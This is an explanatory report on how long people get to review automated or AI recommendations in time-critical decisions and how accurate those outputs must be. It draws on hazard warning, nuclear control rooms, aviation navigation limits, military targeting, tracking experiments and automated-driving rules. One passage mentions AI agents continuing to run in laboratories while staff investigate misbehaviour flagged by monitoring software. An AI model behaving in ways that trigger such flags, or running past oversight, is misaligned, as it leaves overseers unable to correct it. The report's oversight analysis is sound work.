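# Time windows and accuracy tolerances for human review of AI recommendations in time-critical decisions

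## What are a review window and an accuracy tolerance?

A review window is the time a person has to judge an AI recommendation. An accuracy tolerance is the largest error that the person's organisation will accept in the AI's output. Human review means that a person checks the recommendation before it takes effect or while somebody can still stop it. In time-critical decisions, the person must do this while there is still time to act, and the output must be accurate enough for their judgement to be useful. Examples include a partly automated car alerting its driver to steer, a cockpit computer proposing a new descent path, a hospital monitor flagging possible sepsis, a model predicting a tornado's path, and a targeting system adding a building to a list.

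Review windows and accuracy tolerances predate AI. Engineers have long set both kinds of limit for navigation receivers, reactor control rooms and autopilots, and most of the figures in use come from those fields. Guidance on reviewing automated decisions tends to be less definite. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes real-time oversight as the critical window in which an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. It tells organisations to give reviewers sufficient time. Defining "sufficient" in seconds requires drawing a timeline.

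### From event to deadline

In a hypothetical case, sensors in a mountain gully pick up a vibration. Software attributes it to a debris flow (a fast slurry of mud and rock) heading for a road and recommends closing the crossing in the flow's path. A duty officer must approve or reject the recommendation.

| Stage | Seconds after the event | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 0 | The slope gives way |
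| Detection | 0–10 | Sensors register the vibration |
| Computation | 10–20 | Software classifies the signal and predicts where and when the flow will reach the road |
| Delivery | 20–30 | The recommendation travels to the officer's screen |
| Review | 30–90 | The officer judges it |
| Execution | 90–120 | Barriers come down and the last cars clear the crossing |
| Deadline | 120 | The flow reaches the road |

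Lead time is the time from when an output reaches the person to the last moment when action still helps. Here it is 120 − 30 = 90 seconds. The review window is the lead time minus the time needed to carry out the decision, so it is 90 − 30 = 60 seconds. If an officer says yes at second 100, the crossing will not be clear until second 130, 10 seconds after the flow arrives.

If *D* is the deadline, *a* is the time the output arrives and *e* is the execution time, the lead time is *D* − *a* and the review window is *D* − *a* − *e*. Each second added to the output's arrival time or to execution shortens the review window by a second. If the software runs for another 20 seconds to get a better prediction, the officer has 40 seconds left to judge it. If clearing the crossing takes 90 seconds, the window is zero, regardless of the officer's skill or training.

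"Lead time" has other meanings, so figures that use the term may not be comparable. The US National Weather Service's *Lead Time* (2020) defines it as the time from a forecast's reference time to the moment the phenomenon occurs. By that definition, if the reference time in the gully were second 10, when the sensors had registered the vibration, the same warning would have a lead time of 110 seconds, including 20 seconds that the officer never has.

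Nuclear engineers do the same subtraction for operators who rely on alarms rather than AI. A 2023 supplement to the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), covers fires that force operators to leave the main control room and run the plant from panels elsewhere. The overall time window usually starts when the reactor shuts down and ends when action is "no longer beneficial", typically because damage to the core or to equipment has become irreversible. Analysts subtract the delay before operators have enough alarms and readings to recognise the situation, and the time needed for the physical work. The remainder is the time operators have to decide to leave the control room.

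Some of the guidelines' practical warnings also apply to review windows. Plants tend to time single actions in isolation during training, whereas in a real evacuation people walk between panels, talk and wait for each other, so plants underestimate the execution time and overestimate the window. A safety margin on execution also reduces the time left for the decision, so a 10-second margin at the barriers would leave the officer 50 seconds. The crew may also not notice a panel alarm while working through another emergency procedure, so a clock that starts when the alarm is delivered can overstate the time they have for review.

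The deadline is usually an estimate. In a study published by the NRC, analysts simulated accidents in a two-loop pressurised water reactor to find the latest time at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. They then subtracted the time the action takes to get the spare time. Few settings outside engineering have such a good simulator.

### Approval, veto and silence

A system can wait for an operator to approve an action, or it can act unless the operator vetoes it. Aviation researchers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception; writers on AI say that the human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance, and so has no review window for any single decision.

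The default action is what the system does if no human answer arrives before the window closes. Suppose the duty officer is on the telephone and the 90 seconds pass without an answer. If closing the road requires the officer's approval, the road stays open and the flow hits whatever is on it. If the officer has only a veto, the barriers come down. A missed window therefore blocks correct recommendations under approval and lets wrong ones take effect under a veto. A rule that only requires a human to review every recommendation leaves the default action unspecified.

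Sometimes nobody has chosen the default, and whatever was already happening continues. In the control-room fires, smoke and heat eventually force the crew out. But a fire elsewhere in the plant can destroy the controls while the room stays comfortable, so nothing forces the operators to leave. NRC and EPRI warn that they may put off leaving until too little time remains for the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar case in AI laboratories, where AI agents keep running while staff investigate misbehaviour flagged by monitoring software. The paper proposes measuring the "time-to-review-and-patch", from a correct flag to an adequate fix, and treats the whole interval as a temporary and unintended handover of control. Because this measure combines review and execution, it cannot show on its own which of them was slow. It would show overload, since a surge of flags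 lengthens it.

A veto has its own deadline, which need not fall at second 90. The gully system could wait until then and lower the barriers if the officer has not objected, or it could lower them at second 30 and let the officer raise them again. The second arrangement protects the road sooner and does little harm if the alarm was false, because the barriers can be raised. It would not suit an injection or a missile, whose effects cannot be reversed. The time available for a veto is the time until the action's effects become irreversible, minus the time it takes to stop the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, therefore calls for a halt that people have tested and can use before the consequences arrive, with the time-to-halt measured in drills.

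In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent (approval) and gave control as their main reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception (veto) when time pressure and workload were high, or when the task was not very critical. Approval looks safer, but the survey measured preferences and doesn't show which arrangement catches more errors. Its results do fit the warning in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review. With a veto, actions don't have to wait for approval, but the supervisor needs some signal to distinguish a bad action from a merely unusual one.

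*Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that the review window must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the machine should act autonomously within set bounds, and the action should be kept out of the approval queue. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an example from EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

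### How wrong may the output be?

The officer also has to know how far to trust the recommendation. It can be wrong about the place, the time or the kind of thing involved.

An accuracy tolerance for location needs both a distance and a percentage of cases. If the road has another crossing 300 metres away, the officer may close the wrong one when the predicted point is more than 150 metres out, so 150 metres is a sensible distance. But "accurate to 150 metres" can't be tested, because it might mean that the error never exceeds 150 metres or that half of all errors stay below it. In the second case, the officer could close the wrong crossing up to half the time. The tolerance therefore has to include a percentage, such as "within 150 metres in at least 95% of cases". Map-makers and weapons engineers do this with circles around the reported point. The CEP is the radius that contains the true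 position 50% of the time, and the CE90 is the radius that contains it 90% of the time. A percentage alone is not enough either, because any system is right 95% of the time if the circle is large enough.

An error in the predicted arrival time makes the review window shorter or longer than the officer believes. If the software predicts second 120 and the flow arrives at second 100, the officer had 40 seconds and believed it was 60. If the flow arrives later than predicted, the error causes some unnecessary waiting at the barrier. It therefore makes sense for the tolerance to limit only early arrivals, for example by requiring that the flow arrive no more than 15 seconds early in 95% of cases. A careful planner would then count back from second 105 and give the officer 45 seconds.

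Classification has no natural unit for measuring how far off an answer is. A vibration comes from either a debris flow or something else, such as a passing lorry, and the two possible mistakes do very different amounts of harm. The tolerance therefore has to specify which mistakes are acceptable and how often each may occur. It also matters what each rate is a percentage of. Suppose the software recognises 99% of real flows and wrongly raises the alarm for 1% of harmless vibrations, and that one signal in 1,000 is a real flow. Out of 100,000 signals, the 100 real ones produce 99 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 999. The classifier is 99% accurate, but about ten out of eleven alarms on the officer's screen are false.

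The review window needs a probability for the same reason, since reviewers vary in how long they take. If officers take 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and a normal distribution, about 16% of reviews will overrun a 60-second window, even though the average fits. Reliability analysts use this quantity, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and the NRC funded the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate ways of estimating it. The work supports an NRC method that splits a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Of these, detection, understanding and decision-making must all fit inside the review window, and only the decision leaves a timestamp.

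### Answering in time and understanding in time

A click at second 80 shows that the officer answered, but it is very little evidence of what the officer knew. The standard account, *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995), distinguishes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The officer perceives the alert and the name of the crossing. Understanding would include realising that the signal comes from a single sensor next to a quarry road. Projecting would include seeing that cars held at the barrier will queue back onto a bridge further down the same gully.

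Pilots have failed at every level, and several examples appear in a research review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000). In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the evidence of an error failed to perceive it among rows of similar-looking numbers. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew didn't understand what the number meant in that mode, and the aircraft crashed miles short of the runway. Failures of projection are less obvious. On some aircraft, choosing a new landing runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, and pilots who don't expect this often don't check for it.

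People can also be slow to understand what an automated system is doing. The debris-flow officer's review window is one minute, and in the 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, a hurried crew took almost that long to realise that the autopilot was taking the aircraft nearly 180 degrees away from the intended course.

Olson and Sarter (2001) tested consent directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation executed the clearance incorrectly, particularly when it did more than they expected.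 Olson and Sarter attributed this to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next, which in Endsley's terms is mostly a failure of projection, and to poor feedback from the system, which more time alone would not have supplied.

A reviewer may also have enough time and information and still not check the recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which includes not searching for evidence against the machine's answer. EDPS concludes that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person formally approved it. Response times cannot reveal this problem, because a reviewer who approves everything will meet any window. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the reviewer's record of overrides with the machine's error rate, because an operator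 who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing its output.

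## How is positional error bounded, and how does it grow during review?

A reviewer who wants to check a recommended location needs to know how far off it may be and how long that estimate stays valid. Engineers usually bound the error with a circle around the reported point. If the object can move, the circle grows from the moment the sensor takes its reading.

### Circles around the reported point

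Suppose a system reports where something is on flat ground. Its east–west and north–south errors are independent, centre on zero and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, σ. Statisticians call this a circular normal error. The probability that the true position lies within a distance *r* of the reported point is

P(*r*) = 1 − exp(−*r*² / 2σ²)

Setting P to 0.5 and solving for *r* gives CEP = σ√(2 ln 2) = 1.177σ. Setting P to 0.9 gives CE90 = σ√(2 ln 10) = 2.146σ. With σ = 10 metres, half of the true positions lie within 11.8 metres and 90% lie within 21.5 metres. Only 39% lie within 10 metres, a share easily confused with the 68% of errors that fall within one standard deviation on a single axis.

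CE90 is 1.82 times the CEP, so a vendor can truthfully describe the same product as accurate to 12 metres (CEP) or 21 metres (CE90). This ratio holds only if the error is circular and normally distributed, which it often isn't.

Many sensors have larger errors in one direction than in others. A camera on a low-flying drone views the ground at a shallow angle, so a tiny error in that angle moves the computed point a long way along the line of sight but hardly at all sideways. In the extreme case, where all the error lies along one line, the 50% and 90% distances are 0.674σ and 1.645σ, a ratio of 2.44. Multiplying a 10-metre CEP by 1.82, the ratio for circular error, would then give a CE90 of 18 metres when the real figure was 24.

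A constant offset is worse, because repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. If a map sits 20 metres too far east and the readings scatter around each point with a σ of 5 metres, the readings imply a CE90 of 10.7 metres, but fewer than 4% of the true positions fall inside that circle.

Position reports can also contain blunders, such as when software matches an image to the wrong one of two similar roofs. Suppose 95% of reports have a σ of 10 metres and the other 5% are 300 metres out. The blunders raise the CEP from 11.8 to 12.2 metres and the CE90 from 21.5 to 24.3 metres. A buyer who saw only those two figures would have little reason to suspect that one report in twenty gives the location of the wrong building.

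### Alert limits in aviation

Aviation regulators treat gross positional errors separately from ordinary variation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, wrote limits for satellite navigation receivers that are among the most complete specifications of positional tolerance, although they don't address AI review.

ICAO's *Proposals for the Amendment of Annex 10, Volume I* (2010) includes the requirements for APV-I, an approach type in which satellite signals guide the aircraft downwards as well as sideways. The position error must stay within 16 metres horizontally and 20 metres vertically 95% of the time. If it passes the alert limit of 40 metres horizontally or 50 metres vertically, the system must warn the crew within 10 seconds, the time-to-alert. The integrity risk, which is the probability that the error passes a limit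 without a timely warning, may not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach.

Errors above 40 metres come mostly from faults, such as a satellite broadcasting the wrong time, rather than from the ordinary scatter that puts 95% of errors within 16 metres. If that scatter were circular and normal, the chance of an error above 40 metres at any given moment would be about 7 in a billion, far below the permitted integrity risk. Improving everyday accuracy does little about faults, so ICAO also requires a monitor and a warning.

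The limits tighten as the aircraft gets closer to the ground:

| Operation | Horizontal error, 95% of the time | Horizontal alert limit | Time-to-alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En route, continental | 3.7 km | 3.7 km | 5 minutes |
| Terminal area | 740 m | 1.85 km | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach | 220 m | 556 m | 10 seconds |
| APV-I approach | 16 m | 40 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 16 m | 40 m | 6 seconds |

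The crew can begin their review only once the warning sounds, so the 10-second time-to-alert shortens their lead time. During those 10 seconds, an aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second travels 700 metres while its position error exceeds the limit.

For Category I approaches, which bring the aircraft lower before the pilot must see the runway, ICAO allows a vertical alert limit of 10 to 35 metres. Engineers derived the 10 metres from the monitors on the older radio-beam landing system, so that a satellite fault would be no worse than a beam fault at a decision height of 200 feet. The 35 metres comes from a calculation of how large a steady error an aircraft could have and still clear the obstacles below. This limit can be looser because the pilot reads the decision height from an independent instrument, a barometric altimeter, which a satellite fault doesn't affect. ICAO still wants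 a safety analysis of the particular system before anyone uses a limit above 10 metres, because the obstacle calculation didn't cover the risk of an unsafe landing.

ICAO notes that the larger limits would make the operation available more of the time, because the system would have to withdraw its guidance less often.

A 95% error figure needs to specify which sites it covers. For GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, the proposal gives a 95% horizontal error of 5 metres as a global average and 12 metres at the worst site. A user at the worst site who relied on the average would underestimate the error by more than half.

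ICAO circulated these figures as a proposal, but the same alert limits for APV-I appear in the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023). ICAO's standards keep changing, so a designer should use the numbers in the current edition. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026) concerns a further amendment in May 2026.

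### Target location error

The US armed forces call the positional error of a target's coordinates the target location error. Public joint doctrine sorts it into six categories by its 90% radius, the distance from the coordinates within which the target should lie 90% of the time. Category I covers radii up to 6 metres (20 feet), and Category VI covers radii over 305 metres (1,000 feet). A commander can then require a category for a given use without knowing how the analyst measured the point.

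The category is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, which can't be judged from the coordinates alone. A latitude with five decimal places looks accurate to about a metre, whether a trained analyst measured it on overlapping satellite images or a model estimated it from one photograph. The US military therefore certifies the people who measure coordinates, a job it calls mensuration, and accredits the programmes they work in. The governing instruction is CJCSI 3505.01. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public list gives the edition as 3505.01E, *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation*, with the dates 10 August 2022 and 15 August 2024.

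These categories have no counterpart to aviation's time-to-alert. An analyst who measures a parked lorry's position to within 6 metres has produced a Category I coordinate, but once the lorry drives off, that coordinate accurately locates only the parking space.

### How a position ages

The growth of the error follows from a short calculation. Software that has seen a moving object once can predict where it will be after *t* seconds by adding its estimated velocity, multiplied by *t*, to its starting point. The error in the prediction is the error in the starting point plus *t* times the error in the velocity. If the two are independent, their variances add:

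σ(*t*)² = σ₀² + (*s*·*t*)²

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position at detection and *s* is the uncertainty in speed, both on each axis.

In a hypothetical rescue, a camera on a patrol aircraft locates a drifting boat to a CE90 of 50 metres, so σ₀ is 50 / 2.146, or 23.3 metres. Software estimates the drift from wind and current, with *s* = 0.5 metres per second. After 10 minutes, *s*·*t* is 300 metres and σ is √(23.3² + 300²) = 300.9 metres. Multiplying by 2.146 gives a CE90 of about 646 metres.

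| Time since detection | CE90 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 m |
| 1 minute | 82 m |
| 3 minutes | 200 m |
| 5 minutes | 326 m |
| 10 minutes | 646 m |

The area that the helicopter crew would have to search is now about 167 times as large as at detection.

Suppose the crew can only count on finding the boat if the CE90 is at most 500 metres when they arrive. If *T* is that tolerance, the time until the position is too old to use is

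*t*max = √((*T* / 2.146)² − σ₀²) / *s*

which comes to about 464 seconds. Nobody chose that deadline. It follows from the tolerance and the uncertainty in the drift, and it applies even if the people in the boat could survive for hours.

The reviewer has less than the full 464 seconds, because that time starts when the camera takes the picture. If processing and delivery take 60 seconds and the flight takes 180, the review window is 464 − 60 − 180 = 224 seconds. This is the same subtraction as for the road in the gully, except that the deadline is when the position expires. If there is also a physical deadline, the earlier one applies.

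A better camera would barely help, because even a perfect position at detection would only extend the time before the tolerance is exceeded from 464 to 466 seconds. Halving the drift uncertainty would double that time to 927 seconds. An organisation that wants to give its reviewers longer should therefore spend on a better drift forecast or a second sighting of the boat. A new sighting with the same CE90 resets the circle to 50 metres and restarts the time limit. An extra minute of review therefore adds no positional error if the aircraft is still watching the boat, but a good deal if it has flown on.

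The formula holds when the error in the velocity estimate is constant. If the error changed at random every minute, much of it would cancel out, and the CE90 after 10 minutes would be about 210 metres. Both figures could be too small if the boat had an engine and someone aboard wanted to get away. At 10 metres per second, it could be 6 kilometres off in any direction after 10 minutes, so the planner would have to use the boat's top speed instead of a standard deviation. Storm forecasters face the same growth in uncertainty when they draw a warning area.

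### Experiments with a map that is ten seconds old

The formula gives the size of the error but doesn't predict how people use an old position. Researchers at Defence Research and Development Canada tested this with blue force tracking, which shows soldiers where friendly units are on a digital map. The system involves no AI recommendation, but the soldier must make a fast, irreversible decision using a position reported by a machine.

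Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, put volunteers at a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. Friends and enemies differed in weapon, uniform, gait and whether the rifle was raised. The volunteers could press a key at any time to see a handheld map with a blue dot for every friendly soldier.

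The experiment on delay had 24 volunteers, one of whom the researchers excluded for poor performance. Each volunteer worked through four blocks of trials. The map was live in the first and fourth blocks and lagged by 10 seconds in the second and third. The researchers told the volunteers about the lag only in the third block.

The volunteers shot significantly more friends in both delayed blocks than in either live one (F(3,63) = 9.89, p < .01). The warning made no measurable difference (p = .82 between the two delayed blocks). The volunteers shot over 90% of the enemies throughout, with no significant change.

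Every volunteer did the blocks in the same order, but fatigue or practice can't easily explain the result, because performance recovered in the last block and didn't differ from the first (p = .60). The comparison between warned and unwarned volunteers is weaker, because the warning always came after a whole block in which people might have noticed the lag themselves.

Bryant and Smith also used signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell friend from enemy separately from a general readiness to shoot. Ability didn't change significantly, but with 23 people and a good deal of variation between them, this doesn't show that it stayed the same. Readiness to shoot went up. The formula printed for readiness has a minus sign that would reverse this reading, but the extra shots at friends confirm the increase.

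An out-of-date map can lead people to shoot friends because it shows where those friends used to be. A soldier walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in 10 seconds, so on a map that is 10 seconds old, his blue dot is 14 metres behind him. A volunteer who sees a figure in one place and a dot in another may conclude that the figure is not the friend on the map. The volunteers who knew about the lag could in principle have worked out where the dot should be, but that takes time and attention with a possible enemy in view.

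Bryant (2013), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, added civilians to the simulation and tested another 24 people. The delay again made participants more likely to shoot a friend, but it did not affect how often they shot civilians. This result fits the misplaced-dot explanation better than a general increase in willingness to shoot, which should also have led to more civilian shootings. A tracking map doesn't show civilians, so an outdated one can't mislead anyone about where they are.

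The evidence is mixed. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), 36 participants led a section of soldiers to find and support another force under fire, with an accurate map, an inaccurate map or no tracking. The inaccurate map didn't harm their performance. In a further experiment, participants had to decide whether to attack. They sometimes decided faster with accurate tracking, but not more correctly. They also located friendly forces equally well with accurate and inaccurate tracking, although they felt more confident when it was accurate.

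The difference is probably due to how much error each task tolerates. A section leader looking for another force can still find it when the position is somewhat inaccurate. At the checkpoint, the task was to judge whether a dot and a figure were the same man, and an error of 14 metres was enough to get that wrong. If so, how much delay is harmful depends on the task. But Ho and colleagues tested inaccurate positions and Bryant and Smith tested late ones, so other differences between the studies may matter too.

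Ten seconds was a demanding standard for real equipment. Bryant and Smith took it from targets in military exercises, call the choice somewhat arbitrary, and note that systems in use typically lagged by several minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the 2003 Iraq war, troops saw their own positions update within 10 to 15 seconds, while those of other friendly forces took several minutes. The experiments were all simulations, and the volunteers at Bryant and Smith's checkpoint were laboratory staff and students at a computer, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

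### Does ten seconds of delay limit review?

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that at least five seconds pass between an AI system's lethal recommendation and the attack. To show that five seconds is not too long, it cites a similar result, in which delays of roughly ten seconds in positional updates "significantly degraded identification effectiveness". It then treats ten seconds as the point beyond which waiting has real disadvantages.

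The description of the research seems to refer to Bryant and Smith's experiment and, if so, is fair. More exactly, a ten-second delay led people to shoot more friends but did not significantly change how many enemies they shot or their measured ability to tell the two apart.

The experiment doesn't support the conclusion about waiting, because the map was late and nobody made the volunteers wait before they fired. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a picture that updates every second decides on a position at most a second old, while one who spends five seconds on a frozen picture that was already ten seconds old acts on a position from 15 seconds ago. Bryant and Smith also tested only one delay, so their data don't show whether there is a threshold at ten seconds or any other value, and a five-second delay might have done the same harm.

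This removes the maximum review time but not the five-second minimum, which rests on other evidence. If a recommendation comes with a single sighting, the ageing formula gives a better maximum, which varies widely with the target. For a fast attack craft that may turn, the uncertainty in speed might be 10 metres per second on each axis. With the same starting error and tolerance as the boat, its position expires after about 23 seconds. For a building, *s* is zero, so the position never expires.

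### Exact coordinates of the wrong thing

Positional error is the distance between where the output places an object and where the object actually is. Limiting that distance, however tightly, doesn't limit errors of identity, because a system can locate a building precisely and still be wrong about which building it is. Suppose a system places objects within tolerance 90% of the time and, independently, identifies them correctly 80% of the time. It gets both right in 72% of cases, and perfect coordinates would raise that only to 80%.

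The independence is doubtful in practice, because an error in position can cause an error in identity whenever it is larger than the distance between two objects. Suppose a second boat drifts 200 metres from the one that needs help. At detection, it lies well outside the 50-metre circle. After three minutes, the CE90 is about 200 metres, and a crew that flies to the reported point may find the second boat, take it for the first and turn back. The volunteers at the checkpoint had the same problem, because they could get only a position from the map and had to work out for themselves whose it was.

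Reviewers need evidence of a target's identity that is separate from its position. In an earlier experiment in the same report, Bryant and Smith gave volunteers a rifle-mounted device that queried whatever it was aimed at and showed a blue light for a friend. The answer came from the target itself, so the volunteers didn't have to match it to an old position. The device and a live map reduced shots at friends by similar amounts. But if the device's light stays dark, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, and someone in a hurry can easily mistake the dark light for proof of an enemy.

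A building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, a possibility that the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, brought to public attention. If, for illustration, 5% of the buildings on a list of military sites changed use each year and nobody updated the list, about a third of the entries would be wrong after eight years (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Their CE90 would be unchanged, and remeasuring their coordinates would not correct them. The reviewer needs the date when somebody last confirmed the building's use, which is separate from the date of the coordinates and may be years older.

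## How much time do drivers and pilots get, and is it enough?

Driving and aviation are unusual in having written figures for how long a person gets to respond to a machine. Under UN rules, an automated car that signals its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance system in airliners assumed that pilots would respond to its instructions within five seconds. Nobody wrote either figure for the review of AI recommendations, but researchers have tested drivers in well over a hundred experiments and compared the five-second assumption with pilots' responses in recorded flights, so there is good evidence of how well such assumptions match what people do.

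### Regulation 157 step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped their speed at 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

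When the driver must take back control, the system issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). How early it must issue the request depends on the reason.

A planned event is one that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit at the end of the route. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never answers. That takes a good deal of road. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h, waits the minimum ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration it should normally aim for:

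| Seconds after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A visual signal starts, with a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 at the latest | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or jolt | 144 m |
| 10 at the earliest | The car starts to stop by itself | 361 m |
| 19 | The car is stationary | 524 m |

The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

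The system must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, or a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation. No minimum lead time applies, because the system can't give notice of something it hasn't yet detected. The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help.

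If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on the hazard lights and stopping in its own lane or somewhere safer if it can get there. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, even after the ten seconds are up. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane keeping system, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe.

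The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it begins to stop. They don't guarantee that every hazard will be at least ten seconds away. A driver may get a request and meet the fallen load two seconds later.

For those cases, there is a separate emergency manoeuvre that doesn't depend on the driver. The system must carry it out if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not avoid a collision. It may brake as hard as the car can, and it may swerve. At 130 km/h, the car reaches that threshold about 130 metres from a stationary obstacle, or 3.6 seconds away at constant speed. At 60 km/h, the threshold is 28 metres, or 1.7 seconds. The drafters did not allow for human approval on that timescale. If the driver tries to switch the system off, it may stay on until the danger has passed. It may also suppress the driver's steering or pedal input if that input is about to cause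 a collision.

### Is the driver available?

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also monitor signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must assume the driver is unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

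If a driver falls asleep just after the system has confirmed two signs, up to 55 seconds can pass before the car starts to stop: up to 30 seconds before the system reacts, 15 seconds of warning, and the 10-second wait. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in that time. This delay is acceptable only because the system can drive throughout it. A review queue would have no such protection if its operator dozed off for 55 seconds.

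The regulation also has a stricter test for handing over control. During a takeover request, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. This guards against a reflexive grab at the wheel, but a camera can't establish whether the driver has understood the traffic. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers driver assistance systems that drivers must supervise all the time, states in its introduction that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". It adds that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better.

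### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 has changed several times since it entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations' treaty record lists 57 parties to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), an entry in an online index of vehicle regulations, summarises proposals for further changes. One would exempt lane keeping systems approved under a new, broader regulation on automated driving. Another would have national approval authorities consult each other before they approve a system. Neither summary mentions a change to the 4 or 10 seconds, but a manufacturer should check the consolidated text.

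The exemption matters because the new regulation takes a different approach. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two legal forms with different effects.

The first is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was still formally a draft in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object by then. The other form is a global technical regulation, which isn't binding in a country until that country writes it into national law. The US road safety agency NHTSA explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026)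 that each party is expected to start that process for all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

It is less clear whether the new rules keep a fixed number of seconds. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, distinguishes systems that need a person to take over on request from those that don't. The first kind must verify that the person is ready and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds, but the summary gives no times. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. They also show that the drafters were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote.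 A universal ten-second rule is therefore unlikely, though only the adopted text can rule one out.

A manufacturer that has to justify its own figure could choose one that suits its car and road better than ten seconds, or a worse one based on thin evidence. Under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), manufacturers would explain which fallback scenarios they tested and why they tested that many. The revised wording no longer mentions the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. That is a pity, because drivers differ so much in how long they take to respond.

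### How long drivers take

The largest synthesis of the research, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019), pools 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time was measured from the request or the critical event to the driver's intervention. Their mean was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds and a range from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

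That looks comfortable next to a ten-second wait, but each of the 520 numbers is the average for a group of drivers, so individual times vary more widely. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation rose with the mean, so conditions that slowed the average driver also made drivers differ more. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing any task that took their eyes off the road. They were faster when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That last finding is a problem for designers, because a real driver may not have had a request for months.

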